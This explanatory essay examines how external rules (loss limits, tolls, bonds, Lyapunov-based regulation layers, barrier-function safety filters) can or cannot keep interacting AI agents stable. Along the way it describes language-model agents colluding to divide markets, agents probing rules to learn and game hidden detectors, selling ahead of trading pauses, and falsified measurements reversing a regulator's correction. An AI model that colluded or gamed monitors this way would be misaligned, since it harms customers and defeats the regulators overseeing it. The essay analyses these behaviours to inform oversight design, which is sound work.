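# External rules for interacting AI agents: what they can and cannot guarantee about collective stability

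## What it means for external rules to keep interacting agents stable

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal. When many agents share a market, a road network or a pool of resources, the outcome depends on how their actions combine, and the group can fail even if every agent works as its designer intended. External rules are constraints, prices and penalties set and enforced by someone other than the agents and their designers. Such rules have long been applied to people. For example, exchanges pause trading after a sharp fall, and some cities charge drivers to enter the centre. How well such rules would work on AI agents depends a good deal on what "stable" means.

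An agent that manages one client's savings might run a risk check every day. It sells some shares if prices have become more volatile than the client can bear, and halves the holding if the client is down more than 15%. This is prudent for one client. But when a million clients have such agents, the agents all read the same prices and sell at the same time. Their selling pushes prices down, and the fall registers as new volatility in the next day's checks. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated such a market and compared it with one where an older kind of automated adviser had identical views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days. The worst losses caused by the advisers' own trading were 1.47 to 1.90 times larger with the agents that checked daily. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding a tenth of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage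 points.

No agent in that model malfunctions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found much the same using decisions measured from real language models. In their study, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, and hard loss limits outside the language models removed the effect. Finance had a similar problem without AI in October 1987, when investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold into a falling market. In *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, Constantin (2026) reported a warning from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, that AI trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and may need new regulation.

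The daily risk check is an internal rule, because the agent's designer wrote it. An external rule comes from a regulator, which may be a public authority, an exchange, a platform or a piece of software. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rule on pairs of language models running rival firms. Banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When separate software monitored the market results and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

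Whether the agents learn also matters. A learning agent changes its behaviour with experience, including its experience of the rules. Kohli's agents apply a fixed risk formula, so a regulator can work out beforehand how they will respond to a trading pause. A learning agent might discover how far prices fall before a pause begins, and sell before they fall that far.

### Four things that go by the name of stability

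Sometimes "stable" means that a system converges, as when prices or traffic flows settle. It can also mean only that the system stays within bounds, like a share price that swings by 5% every day inside a 7% band without ever settling. Engineers often mean that a system returns to an acceptable state after a shock, and it may be impossible to tell from a calm market whether it would. Financial supervisors worry most about cascades, in which one agent's reaction sets off others and the disturbance grows as it spreads.

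A cascade can appear abruptly as agents react more strongly to falling prices. Suppose every 1% fall in price makes agents sell enough to push the price down by a further g%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to a total of 1 + g + g² + … percent, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. The total is 2% when g is 0.5 and 10% when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until the agents run out of shares to sell or something outside the loop stops them. Kohli uses similar reasoning to derive a critical share of agent-managed money, assuming that price impact is proportional to the amount sold. In the fuller simulation, where impact grows more slowly than sales, the change is less abrupt, and the worst losses rise roughly with the square root of the agents' market share.

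In practice, a system can have one of these properties and lack another. Kohli's agents barely changed the market's overall volatility but made its worst days much worse, so an observer who checked only whether prices usually stayed in their normal range would have missed the problem.

A system can have all four properties and still be bad. Suppose two firms can both sell two products, and the price of each product falls as its total output rises. If each firm keeps to a different product, both can charge nearly what a monopolist would. A firm that enters its rival's market may gain for a round, but the rival can retaliate, and then both earn less, so neither enters. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also collusion, which is conduct that keeps prices or profits above the competitive level, with or without an explicit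 agreement. The language models in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues divided markets in roughly this way. Prices under such an arrangement can be steady, stay in range and recover from shocks without any cascade, while customers pay more than they would under competition. A regulator who aimed only at calm prices would count it as a success. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, named both collusion and amplified volatility as dangers of AI trading agents. The two dangers need different remedies, and a remedy for volatility could in principle protect collusion.

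### Limits, tolls and sanctions

A speed limiter in the engine, a road charge and a speeding fine all discourage fast or needless driving, but in quite different ways.

The limiter is a hard limit, which makes the action impossible. In *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, Criado, Argente and colleagues call this "regimentation". They describe software marketplaces in which a program called a governor stands between each agent and the market and lets through only the actions that the rules permit, whatever the agent's motives. But a governor can block only what passes through it. Criado and colleagues add that designers sometimes prefer to leave a rule breakable, since agents may break it for the good of the organisation.

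A toll permits an action but charges for it, ideally an amount equal to the harm the action does to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. The paper also considers tiny taxes on each interaction between agents, to discourage floods of messages. The regulator sets the price but doesn't control how often agents then take the action, and an agent with a large budget and an urgent goal may just pay.

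Sanctions apply only after somebody detects a breach. If a breach is worth 100 to an agent and the regulator catches one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed 500 to make obeying the better choice. An agent may own nothing, so the regulator may be unable to collect that penalty. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence work and forfeit it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. The bond makes the penalty collectable, but only up to the amount deposited.

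### Measure, decide, act

All of these rules rely on the same loop, in which the regulator measures something, decides whether to respond, and acts. Even a permanent position cap requires checking every order. The loop can fail at any stage, and delay is probably the most underestimated cause of failure.

Suppose a system is off its target by some error, and in each period the regulator subtracts k times the error it last measured. With up-to-date measurements, the error shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2. If measurements arrive one period late, k has to stay below 1, and if they arrive two periods late, it has to stay below about 0.62. A regulator that tries to remove the whole error at once (k = 1) succeeds in a single step when the data are current. With data one period old, an error that starts at 1 runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on forever, and the delay alone causes this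 oscillation. A regulator with late measurements therefore has to make smaller corrections, which is a problem when the system changes quickly. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, for example, the sell orders that follow a fake headline all arrive within one decision cycle.

Missing information causes a different problem by letting breaches go unnoticed. Criado and colleagues describe a case from mWater, an electronic market for water rights modelled on Spanish law. Parties must register a transfer within fifteen days, but they have to start the registration themselves. If A sells a right to B and neither registers the deal, nothing stops A from continuing to act as the owner. The market's software detects only what happens inside the market, so the breach comes to light when someone complains, and Criado and colleagues propose building in a complaints procedure.

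A regulator can also monitor a measure that doesn't predict losses. Kohli tried to forecast the next period's worst agent-driven losses across 240 simulated economies. An index built from the agents' total buying and selling, public returns and an estimate of price impact explained 56% of the variation in these losses in economies held back for testing. The concentration of AI providers, which is much easier to look up, explained none of it.

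### From robot traffic laws to a "regulation layer"

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes governing robots that share a space with social laws, which are restrictions fixed in advance that every programmer obeys and can count on others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, none collide head-on and none have to negotiate. The paper rejects two alternatives. Having one programmer write all the robots' programs is impractical in an open system, where robots come and go and have different owners. If the robots instead negotiated each time they met, they might do little else.

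Shoham and Tennenholtz proved this for robots on a square grid of n rows and n columns. Their simplest law sends every robot along one fixed winding route through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the whole grid to reach an adjacent square. A more refined law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, sets up one-way lanes with priority at junctions. It also prevents collisions, and when the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot n steps takes at most about three times as long. They also showed that the general problem of finding a good law automatically is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

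The collision theorem holds only "provided that all programmers abide by the law". In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) asked what happens when agents have different designers and obey only if it suits them. He called a law stable if breaking it is irrational for an agent that wants the best guaranteed result, given that the other agent obeys. Such a law exists for some encounters, but he proved that others have none.

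Electronic institutions extended the idea from fixed laws to running software. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, uses the Spanish fish market as its model. Sellers deliver, buyers register, and an auction and payment follow. At each stage, an agent can make only the moves its role allows. The institution governs these interactions but not the agent's own decisions, such as whether to bid and how much.

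A recent version from control engineering, by Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Networked AI*, places a "regulation layer" above a network of agents that keep learning while they work. The layer relies on a Lyapunov function, which gives a single number for how far the whole system is from its desired state. If that number always falls, the system is stable. When an agent's next update looks likely to raise the number, the layer shrinks the update. Song and colleagues prove stability under a list of assumptions, but note that an adversary who falsifies the measurements could weaken or even reverse the correction.

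### Why markets and roads, and where they mislead

Markets and roads are the usual analogies for good reasons. In both, strangers pursue their own ends, each makes things harder for the rest, and an authority has to govern them without knowing what they are thinking. Both also have decades of records. But AI agents differ from traders and drivers in ways that directly matter for the rules.

Speed is the most obvious difference. A ten-second measurement lag hardly matters to a motorist but is very long for software that trades in milliseconds. Acting also takes an agent almost no effort, so it can negotiate by brute force, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human checkers could keep up with the volume.

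Then there is copying. Many agents may be instances of one model, and even different models tend to agree. Kohli puts a number on this. As the number of clients grows, the effective number of independent decision-makers approaches

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)],

where h is the part of each agent's view that is personal to its client, ρ is the overlap between different providers' models and H measures how concentrated the providers are. At the estimated values (0.4, 0.48 and 0.66) the answer is about two. Millions of agents form views like two investors, and perfectly even competition among providers would raise the figure only to 3.5. It would be easy to conclude that model monoculture, the reliance of many agents on the same few models, caused the crash described earlier. In Kohli's simulation it did not: shared views mostly moved money from one share to another, and the market-wide selling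 came from risk checks that fired together.

A third difference is that agents can change identity more easily than drivers can. A banned agent can return within seconds under a new name, or under a thousand new names, so Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to carry an unforgeable cryptographic identifier tied to a legal owner.

Agents can probe a rule to learn how it is enforced, much as drivers learn where the speed cameras are, but far more systematically. Researchers disagree about how to deal with this. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents so that they cannot game it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the whole rulebook, including the penalties, and rely on agents to respond to it. Publishing the penalties while hiding the detectors might be a workable compromise, though an agent that breaks enough rules will still learn something about the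 detectors.

### Three grades of claim

A guarantee is a statement that holds in every case that meets its conditions. The robot traffic laws guarantee that robots on that grid will never collide if they all obey. Such a guarantee is only as useful as its conditions are realistic, and this one no longer applies if a single robot disobeys.

Most evidence about AI agents is of a different grade, because it shows only an observed improvement. Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%, which is a large drop, but these are averages over 90 runs for each set of rules, and the firms still colluded severely in five of the 90 runs with penalties. Different models or a longer game could give a different figure.

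The remaining grade is a proof that rules of a given type cannot produce a given result. An early example is Tennenholtz's proof that some encounters have no stable law. Such proofs apply only to the type of rule they cover, and Tennenholtz's laws restrict what agents may do without penalizing disobedience. If a regulator can add a fine, that changes what each agent stands to gain, and the original proof no longer applies.

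## What a stability theorem for a regulation layer proves

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. We can tell where it will end up without calculating its path, because its energy keeps falling and is lowest at the bottom. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this idea into a general method in 1892. In his method, a function V, called the Lyapunov function, takes the place of energy. V must be zero in the desired state, and in every other state it must be positive and decreasing over time.

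With many agents, V can combine the errors of all the agents. Suppose two agents manage stock at two warehouses that supply each other, and V is half the sum of the squared errors. If the errors go from 3 and 1 to 1 and 2, V falls from 5 to 2.5, even though the second warehouse is now further off target. So a regulator with such a function doesn't need every agent to improve at every step.

A proof that the system reaches its desired state must show that V falls and that it doesn't level off while an error remains. If V starts at 1 and falls by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, it keeps falling but levels off at 0.8. There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function, and failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unstable. Whoever chooses V also chooses which state counts as desired, so if V measures the distance from a cartel's price, a stability proof shows that the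 cartel will last.

### How the regulation layer works

In Song and colleagues' network, an agent adjusts its parameters only when its prediction error exceeds a set threshold. It then computes the adjustment that would best serve its own task, and the regulation layer determines how much of that adjustment takes effect.

Calculating V for the whole network at every step would mean gathering everyone's data in one place. The layer instead treats V as roughly the sum of local energies, one for each agent, which depend on the agent's own state and on what it receives from its neighbours. Before adjusting, each agent predicts how much its local energy would change, ΔV. The throttle, Γ, is then

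Γ = 1 if ΔV is zero or negative,

Γ = exp(−κΔV) if ΔV is positive,

where κ is a positive constant that sets how severe the throttle is. If κ is 1, a predicted rise of 0.1 lets through 90% of the adjustment, a rise of 1 lets through 37% and a rise of 3 only 5%. The regulated update is

new parameters = old parameters − Γ × η × g,

where η is the agent's normal step size and g is its gradient, the direction in which its own costs rise fastest.

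Γ is always positive, so the throttle makes an adjustment smaller but cannot block or reverse it. It also acts on learning rather than actions. The agents in Kohli's simulated crash followed a fixed risk formula, so a throttle on learning would not have slowed their selling.

### What Theorem 3 assumes

The stability result of Song and colleagues is their Theorem 3. Under its assumptions, V for the whole network falls in each step by at least the sum, over all agents, of

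Γ × η × c × ‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖ is the size of the agent's gradient and c is a positive constant. It follows that V settles at some value and that every agent's gradient shrinks to zero, so learning stops. The network might still stop in the wrong place. To prove that it returns to the desired state, Song and colleagues add that only one equilibrium is possible where learning stops, and that V is lowest there.

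V must also have a floor and change smoothly. The other assumptions are more demanding:

- **Aligned goals.** A step that serves an agent's own task must also lower its local energy, by at least a fixed proportion μ of ‖g‖² per unit of step size. This has to hold for every agent at every step.
- **Bounded variation.** The predicted rise in an agent's energy never exceeds some ceiling. Without a ceiling, Γ could shrink towards zero and freeze learning too early. Clipping large inputs and updates can enforce this.
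- **Weak coupling.** The sum of local energies leaves out some of the effects that agents have on each other. This leftover may grow in each step only by a small fraction, ρ, of the same squared gradients.
- **Small steps.** The step size must be less than 2μ/L, where L measures how sharply the local energy curves. Larger steps can overshoot.

Under the weak coupling assumption, the leftover cannot grow when no agent is learning, because the gradients are then zero. Song and colleagues also include in the leftover every part of an agent's state except its parameters, so a trader's cash and holdings would count. A fake headline that disrupted the market while the agents' parameters stayed fixed would break the assumption. The theorem therefore describes how a network settles after a disturbance ends and doesn't cover continuing shocks.

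Theorem 3 requires the constant c = μ − Lη/2 − ρ to be positive, which means alignment must lower V by more than overshoot and coupling raise it. The throttle scales each step by a factor Γ, and the proof requires only that Γ doesn't shrink to zero. Without the throttle (Γ fixed at 1), the same proof would work and the guaranteed fall in V would be at least as fast. If an agent accurately predicts the effect of its own step, the theorem's assumptions imply that it never predicts a rise, so the throttle never engages. The theorem therefore proves that aligned, weakly coupled agents settle down and that throttling doesn't prevent this, but it doesn't prove that throttling makes them settle.

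### The throttle and a misaligned agent

A small example shows how much depends on alignment. Suppose the system is a single number x with a target of zero, V = x²/2, the step size is 0.1, and κ = 1. An agent that also aims for zero multiplies x by 0.9 at each step, so V falls every time and the throttle stays at 1.

Now suppose the agent's own goal pushes x away from zero, multiplying it by 1.1 at each step if there is no throttle. From x = 1, V would rise by 0.105, so the throttle is exp(−0.105), or 0.90, and x moves to about 1.09 instead of 1.1. From x = 5, V would rise by 2.625, so the throttle is 0.07, and x moves to about 5.04 instead of 5.5. The drift slows as x grows, and getting from 5 to 6 takes about 45 steps instead of two. But every step still moves x further from zero, and x eventually passes any limit. The delay may help if someone uses it to intervene, but the system is unstable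 with or without the throttle.

A milder conflict is probably more typical of commercial agents. Suppose the agent's goal is x = 2. The throttle slightly slows its move from 0 to 2, but the agent still reaches 2 and stays there. The system is stable at 2 instead of at its own goal of 0, because the two goals conflict everywhere between those points.

Song and colleagues suggest securing alignment by either adding a stability term to each agent's objective or altering each adjustment so that it points in a direction that lowers V. Either could work in these examples because it changes what the agent learns. But both require access to every agent's training, so they are hardly external rules. An exchange that sees only orders does not have that access.

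In the same paper's experiment, up to six agents, some recognising objects and others steering, learned to reach a target in a grid world while avoiding obstacles, including some absent from their initial training. Song and colleagues counted the operations needed until the agents did this reliably. Going from two agents to six multiplied the fitted number of operations by about 1.4 for the network and by eight for a single system trained on everything together. This is evidence that the network needs less computation to learn, but the experiment did not test stability, because it did not track V or compare runs with and without the throttle.

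### How delay limits correction

Even a regulator who can push x back towards zero has to make smaller corrections when its measurements are late. If they are d periods old and the regulator subtracts k times the measured error, the system follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits Levin and May, and later Kuruklis, with the result that the error decays to zero if and only if k lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Avoiding overshooting the target after a steady error requires a stricter limit of k ≤ dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹.

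| Delay in periods | k must stay below this for stability | Largest k without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 |

For long delays, the stability limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the correction that a regulator can safely make. If agents act every second and the regulator's figures are ten seconds old, removing 15% of the observed error each second exceeds the limit.

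The same limit applies to learning systems. In *PipeMare*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied neural networks trained on hardware that computes each adjustment from out-of-date parameters. They derived the same bound for the learning step, and in their simulation, training with a step of 0.2, which is safe without delay, diverged at a delay of ten. They corrected for this by making the steps smaller as the delay grows. A short delay need not do much damage. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026), the part of the error bound that comes from delay depends on the delay multiplied by the step size, so smaller steps reduce it.

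Delay also makes a Lyapunov function harder to find. With k = 0.5 and a delay of one period, an error that starts at 1 takes the values 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and eventually shrinks to zero. The system is stable, yet x²/2 rises from zero after the third value, because the next correction is based on the earlier error of 0.5. A working Lyapunov function must therefore include past errors as well as the current one. For a market, that would probably mean counting orders already on their way. Theorem 3 accounts for communication delays only through the coupling leftover, so it assumes that their effects are small.

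### Agents that are stable alone and unstable together

The ecologist Robert May, who also worked on the delay condition, asked in 1972 what happens to stability as a system grows. Many ecologists thought that a richer web of species would be steadier. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), May meant his model partly as a polemic against this view. Every species in it recovers from a disturbance when left alone, at a rate of 1. May then connected the species at random. Any two interact with probability C, called the connectance, and the strengths of the interactions vary around zero with standard deviation σ. When the number of species, N, is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

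σ√(NC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if this number is above 1. *Dispersal-induced instability in complex ecosystems* gives the same criterion in squared form, σ²NC < 1.

The square root comes from partial cancellation. Each member is affected by about NC others, some pushing it up and some down, and the sum of random pushes typically grows with the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable when these pushes outweigh its members' tendency to recover. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, describe this geometrically. The growth rates of all patterns of disturbance fill a circle in the complex plane, centred at minus the recovery rate, with radius σ√(NC). If any of the circle extends to the right of the imaginary axis, some pattern of disturbance grows.

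For AI agents with an interaction strength of 0.3 and a connectance of 0.1, the criterion gives 0.95 for a system of 100 agents, which is stable, and 1.34 for a system of 200, which is unstable. The system becomes unstable at about 111 agents. If an authority approved agents one at a time by testing whether each recovers from a shock, all 200 would pass, because each does recover on its own. The 112th agent is no worse than the 111th, so no test of that agent alone could reveal a problem. The authority would need to know how many agents there are, how many others each one affects, and how strongly. It could then cap the number of agents, cut links, or require agents to correct themselves faster, at a rate above 1.34 for 200 agents.

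Splitting a large population of agents into separate groups does little for stability unless it also reduces the number of links. If the links are only rearranged, each agent is still affected by as many others as before. Rearranging can help more in small systems. In May's example, a random web of 12 species in which 15% of pairs interact is almost never stable, but it is stable 35% of the time when the same number of interactions is packed into three separate blocks of four. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) rates separating agents into distinct environments as a real but weak control.

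Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, found a similar gap for AI models that keep retraining and influence each other. Each model alone returns to its reference state at a rate of 0.1. The coupling pushes each model in the opposite direction to its neighbours' average deviation. With five models, the group becomes unstable when the coupling exceeds 0.40 if they all influence each other, 0.124 if they form a ring, and 0.10 if they form a star around one hub. The disturbance grows when neighbours deviate in opposite directions. In a star, the hub can move one way and all the others the opposite way, so each side drives the other further out. When all five models influence each other, they cannot each deviate in the opposite direction to all the others, so the group tolerates more coupling.

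That ranking depends on the direction of the influence. If the models copied their neighbours, the limit would be 0.10 for all three shapes, so Nagaraj's result doesn't support connecting every model to every other in general. The mathematical model is also linear, and Nagaraj tested it by simulating its equations, not with trained networks.

Two of Nagaraj's other findings are useful to a regulator whatever the shape of the network. The simplest Lyapunov function certifies the star network only up to a coupling of 0.08, although the network is stable up to 0.10, so a failed certificate doesn't prove instability. Checking the Lyapunov inequality every day on the live models would also be pointless, because it holds in every state if the coupling is within the certified range. Even a system whose parameters have blown up would pass, and by the widest margin. The regulator has to check the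 coupling itself, which somebody has to measure and declare honestly.

### Real networks are not random

The obvious objection to May is that real ecosystems and markets are not assembled at random, and the data support it. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* analysed 116 food webs and found no link between stability and the number of species, the connectance or the spread of interaction strengths. *Evolution of foraging behaviour induces variable complexity-stability relationships in mutualist-exploiter-predator communities* notes that earlier work on models and real ecosystems had found negative, positive and no correlation between connectance and stability.

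The figure of 111 agents is therefore not a forecast for any real group. But May's argument is still a counterexample to the inference that a system must be stable because its parts are. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) provides another. It tested seven language models in simulated bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding, and found that choices that protected the individual agent could bring down the group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises those who deploy agents to test how they interact, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

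Allesina and Tang later studied particular kinds of links instead of purely random ones. They found that predator–prey links, where one side gains what the other loses, stabilise a network, while competition and mutual help destabilise it. With normally distributed strengths, making every link predator–prey would lower the figure for 200 agents from 1.34 to about 0.49, which is stable. An even mixture of mutual help and mutual harm would raise the figure for 100 agents from 0.95 to about 1.55. Predator–prey networks can remain stable at any size if the pairs are tightly coupled. Allesina and Tang also proved that giving a predator–prey network a realistic food-web structure makes it less likely to be stable.

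May's assumption of random interactions could well be too optimistic for AI agents. The pushes in his model cancel because half of them go each way, but agents that all sell when others sell push in the same direction. If every link had a strength of 0.3 and the same sign, the pushes on each agent would add up to 0.3 × NC, and the limit would drop from 111 agents to about 33. Using different models would not remove this problem. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a fleet of agents with no shared model, prompt or tool still carries a risk of joint losses, because the agents respond to each other, and more strongly in bad conditions. Their responses multiply that risk by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the strength of the response. For λ = 0.6, the formula gives 2.5 and the simulation gave 2.49.

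Yang, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Time delays modulate the stability of complex ecosystems* that long delays usually destabilise large communities, but short ones can speed up their recovery. The delay equation above shows how a short delay can help. With k = 0.2 and no delay, 80% of the error remains after each period. With a delay of one period, this share eventually drops to 72%, because each correction is sized for the earlier, larger error. Slightly old data may therefore do no harm when a regulator's tools are weak, but it can destabilise the system when the regulator corrects aggressively.

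### What hard limits can prove

A hard limit can work against an agent with the wrong goal, where the throttle failed, because its proof doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Control engineers use a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. A safety filter checks each proposed action and allows it only if h would keep at least a set share of its current value, say half. Half of a positive number is positive, so the system never reaches the edge.

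For the agent that pushes x away from zero, a limit of 6 gives h = 6 − x. From 5, the agent proposes 5.5, which the filter allows because it leaves half of h. The agent then proposes 6.05, and the filter reduces this to 5.75. The next positions are 5.875 and 5.9375, and x never reaches 6, however long the agent tries and whatever it learns. With the throttle, the same agent passed 6 after about 45 steps.

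The filter guarantees only that x stays within bounds. It doesn't bring x back to zero, and this agent would press against the limit forever. Inside the limits, a group of agents could also oscillate or settle on a collusive price.

The proof also requires a model of the system, because the filter must predict where each action leads. If an outside shock can move x by up to 0.2 between checks, the filter must stop the agent at 5.8. If nobody knows how large the shocks can be, no margin is certain to be enough. The filter also needs enough power to keep the system safe. A car moving at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second each second, needs 56 metres to stop. A filter that used only the distance to the wall, and not the car's speed, would brake too late. In finance, a holding that takes three days to sell poses a similar problem.

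Engineers have some of this knowledge for machines. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, warns that the models' decisions can make sense locally but contradict one another across a network. It cites early work on swarms in which safety filters keep coordination within certified boundaries. In the longer term, it aims to treat a language-driven agent as a bounded disturbance that a filter can correct. This is attractive because engineers have to model the machines and their surroundings but not the language model's reasoning.

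In a market, a model of the system is largely a model of the agents, because the next price depends on what the other agents do. A position cap limits what each trader holds without such a model, but bounding the price requires an assumption about how selling moves it. Suppose each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01% of its starting value. If 1,000 agents hold at most one unit each, selling everything lowers the price by at most 10%. With 10,000 agents under the same cap, the bound is 100%, so the cap offers no protection. To keep the bound from growing with the number of agents, the cap would have to apply to their total holdings.

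Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that AI alignment should make much more use of formal control theory, and describes what each of its methods assumes. Deterministic control assumes perfect knowledge of how the system behaves. Robust control allows for errors in the model up to a known size. Stochastic control allows for noise, but its bounds often hold only with high probability. Perrier favours stochastic control for language models, and it seems the most realistic of the three. But Perrier's illustration relies on a linear equation for training and a known linear link from a model's parameters to its behaviour, and nobody has such equations for a market of competing AI agents.

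### Ashby's law of requisite variety

May's question about large systems grew out of computer studies by M. R. Gardner and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby is better known for a 1956 law about how many different responses a regulator needs, which he summarized as "only variety can destroy variety." Suppose a regulator faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has three possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response then produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the three responses together produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least four different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

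The law limits how far a crude rule can narrow outcomes. If the condition about disturbances holds, a choice between halting a market and leaving it open can at best halve the number of outcomes. A regulator who wanted one exact price after every kind of shock would need many more responses.

A regulator need not be as complex as the agents it governs. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, yet it works in many kinds of weather because any temperature within a degree or two of the target will do. It also acts repeatedly, and ten on-or-off decisions allow 1,024 different sequences. The condition about disturbances often fails as well, because one response can work for many disturbances. Closing an exchange, for example, stops trading there whatever caused the panic. Some rules also reduce the variety that a regulator has to respond to. When every robot keeps to the right, the regulator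 no longer has to deal with head-on encounters one by one.

Having enough responses does not guarantee success either, since the regulator must also pick the right one in time. In the delay example, k can take any value, so the regulator has unlimited variety. But when measurements are ten periods old, any correction of 0.15 or more still makes the error grow.

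## What game theory says about rules for agents that learn

Song and colleagues' stability theorem assumes that whatever serves an agent's own task also serves the system. Game theory doesn't need this assumption, because it covers agents whose interests may conflict. It is used to predict what each agent will do, given what the others do. The usual prediction is an equilibrium of the kind defined earlier, often called a Nash equilibrium. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has one, provided that players may choose at random. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose at random, picking each move a third of the time. But Nash's proof doesn't show that agents who start with other strategies will ever reach an equilibrium.

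### Low regret and what it guarantees

Learning agents can aim for the easier goal of low regret. An agent's regret per round is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight, divided by the number of rounds. A no-regret algorithm drives this to zero over time, whatever the other agents do.

The standard example is multiplicative weights. The agent gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have paid well, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the proof that its regret per round after n rounds is at most

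2h√(ln k / n),

where k is the number of actions and payoffs run from 0 to h. With 15 possible prices and payoffs up to 1, this is 0.033 after 10,000 rounds. The randomness is essential, because an opponent who can predict an agent's every move can keep its regret at half the maximum payoff or more.

When all agents have low regret, their joint play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result holds in every finite game, and no agent needs to know what the others want. It is probably the most general guarantee available about learning agents, but it is weak.

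Hartline's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose one player plays scissors and the other plays paper, and they switch every round forever. Each averages zero. Always playing rock would also have averaged zero, always paper −3.5 and always scissors −2.5, so neither player has any regret. Yet a player who had replaced every paper with rock would have won every round. Swap regret measures this missed gain, here 1 per round. Agents with low swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurs. Hartline describes how to build such an agent from ordinary no-regret algorithms, using one copy for each action.

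Potential games allow a stronger guarantee. In these games, a single number falls whenever one agent changes its action to its own benefit, so that number serves as a Lyapunov function. Drivers choosing between congested routes play a potential game. If they adjust in small enough steps, the number keeps falling until no driver can gain by switching, and the traffic itself settles, not just its average over time.

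### What the averages hide

Players' average play can converge even if they never stop changing their actions. If Hartline's two players take turns playing their best reply to each other, they cycle forever through the six combinations that aren't ties. Their average play over the cycle is a correlated equilibrium, and neither player has any swap regret in the long run. A market equivalent would be a price that keeps swinging between 60 and 140 but averages 100.

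The average can also be bad. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes simulations of multiplicative weights and a related no-regret algorithm in a market with 15 price levels, where prices reliably fell to the competitive level. This result depended on the particular algorithms, because no-regret algorithms can produce any coarse correlated equilibrium, and the same paper constructs one with arbitrarily high prices. A regulator who required only low regret would therefore not have ruled out collusion.

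### Two impossibility theorems

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) asked whether play itself could converge. They call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's next step may depend on what everyone is doing and on its own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Most practical learning algorithms are uncoupled. A trading agent, for example, can see its rivals' orders but not their payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

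In one example, three players each choose A or B. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. Suppose players 2 and 3 do this, but player 1 picks A 52% of the time. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, these choices would be the equilibrium, and player 1 should stay put. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so it has to stay put in both games. The same argument applies to each player, so no player corrects its own drift. The growth rates of all the patterns of disturbance then add up to zero, so if some patterns shrink, another must grow.

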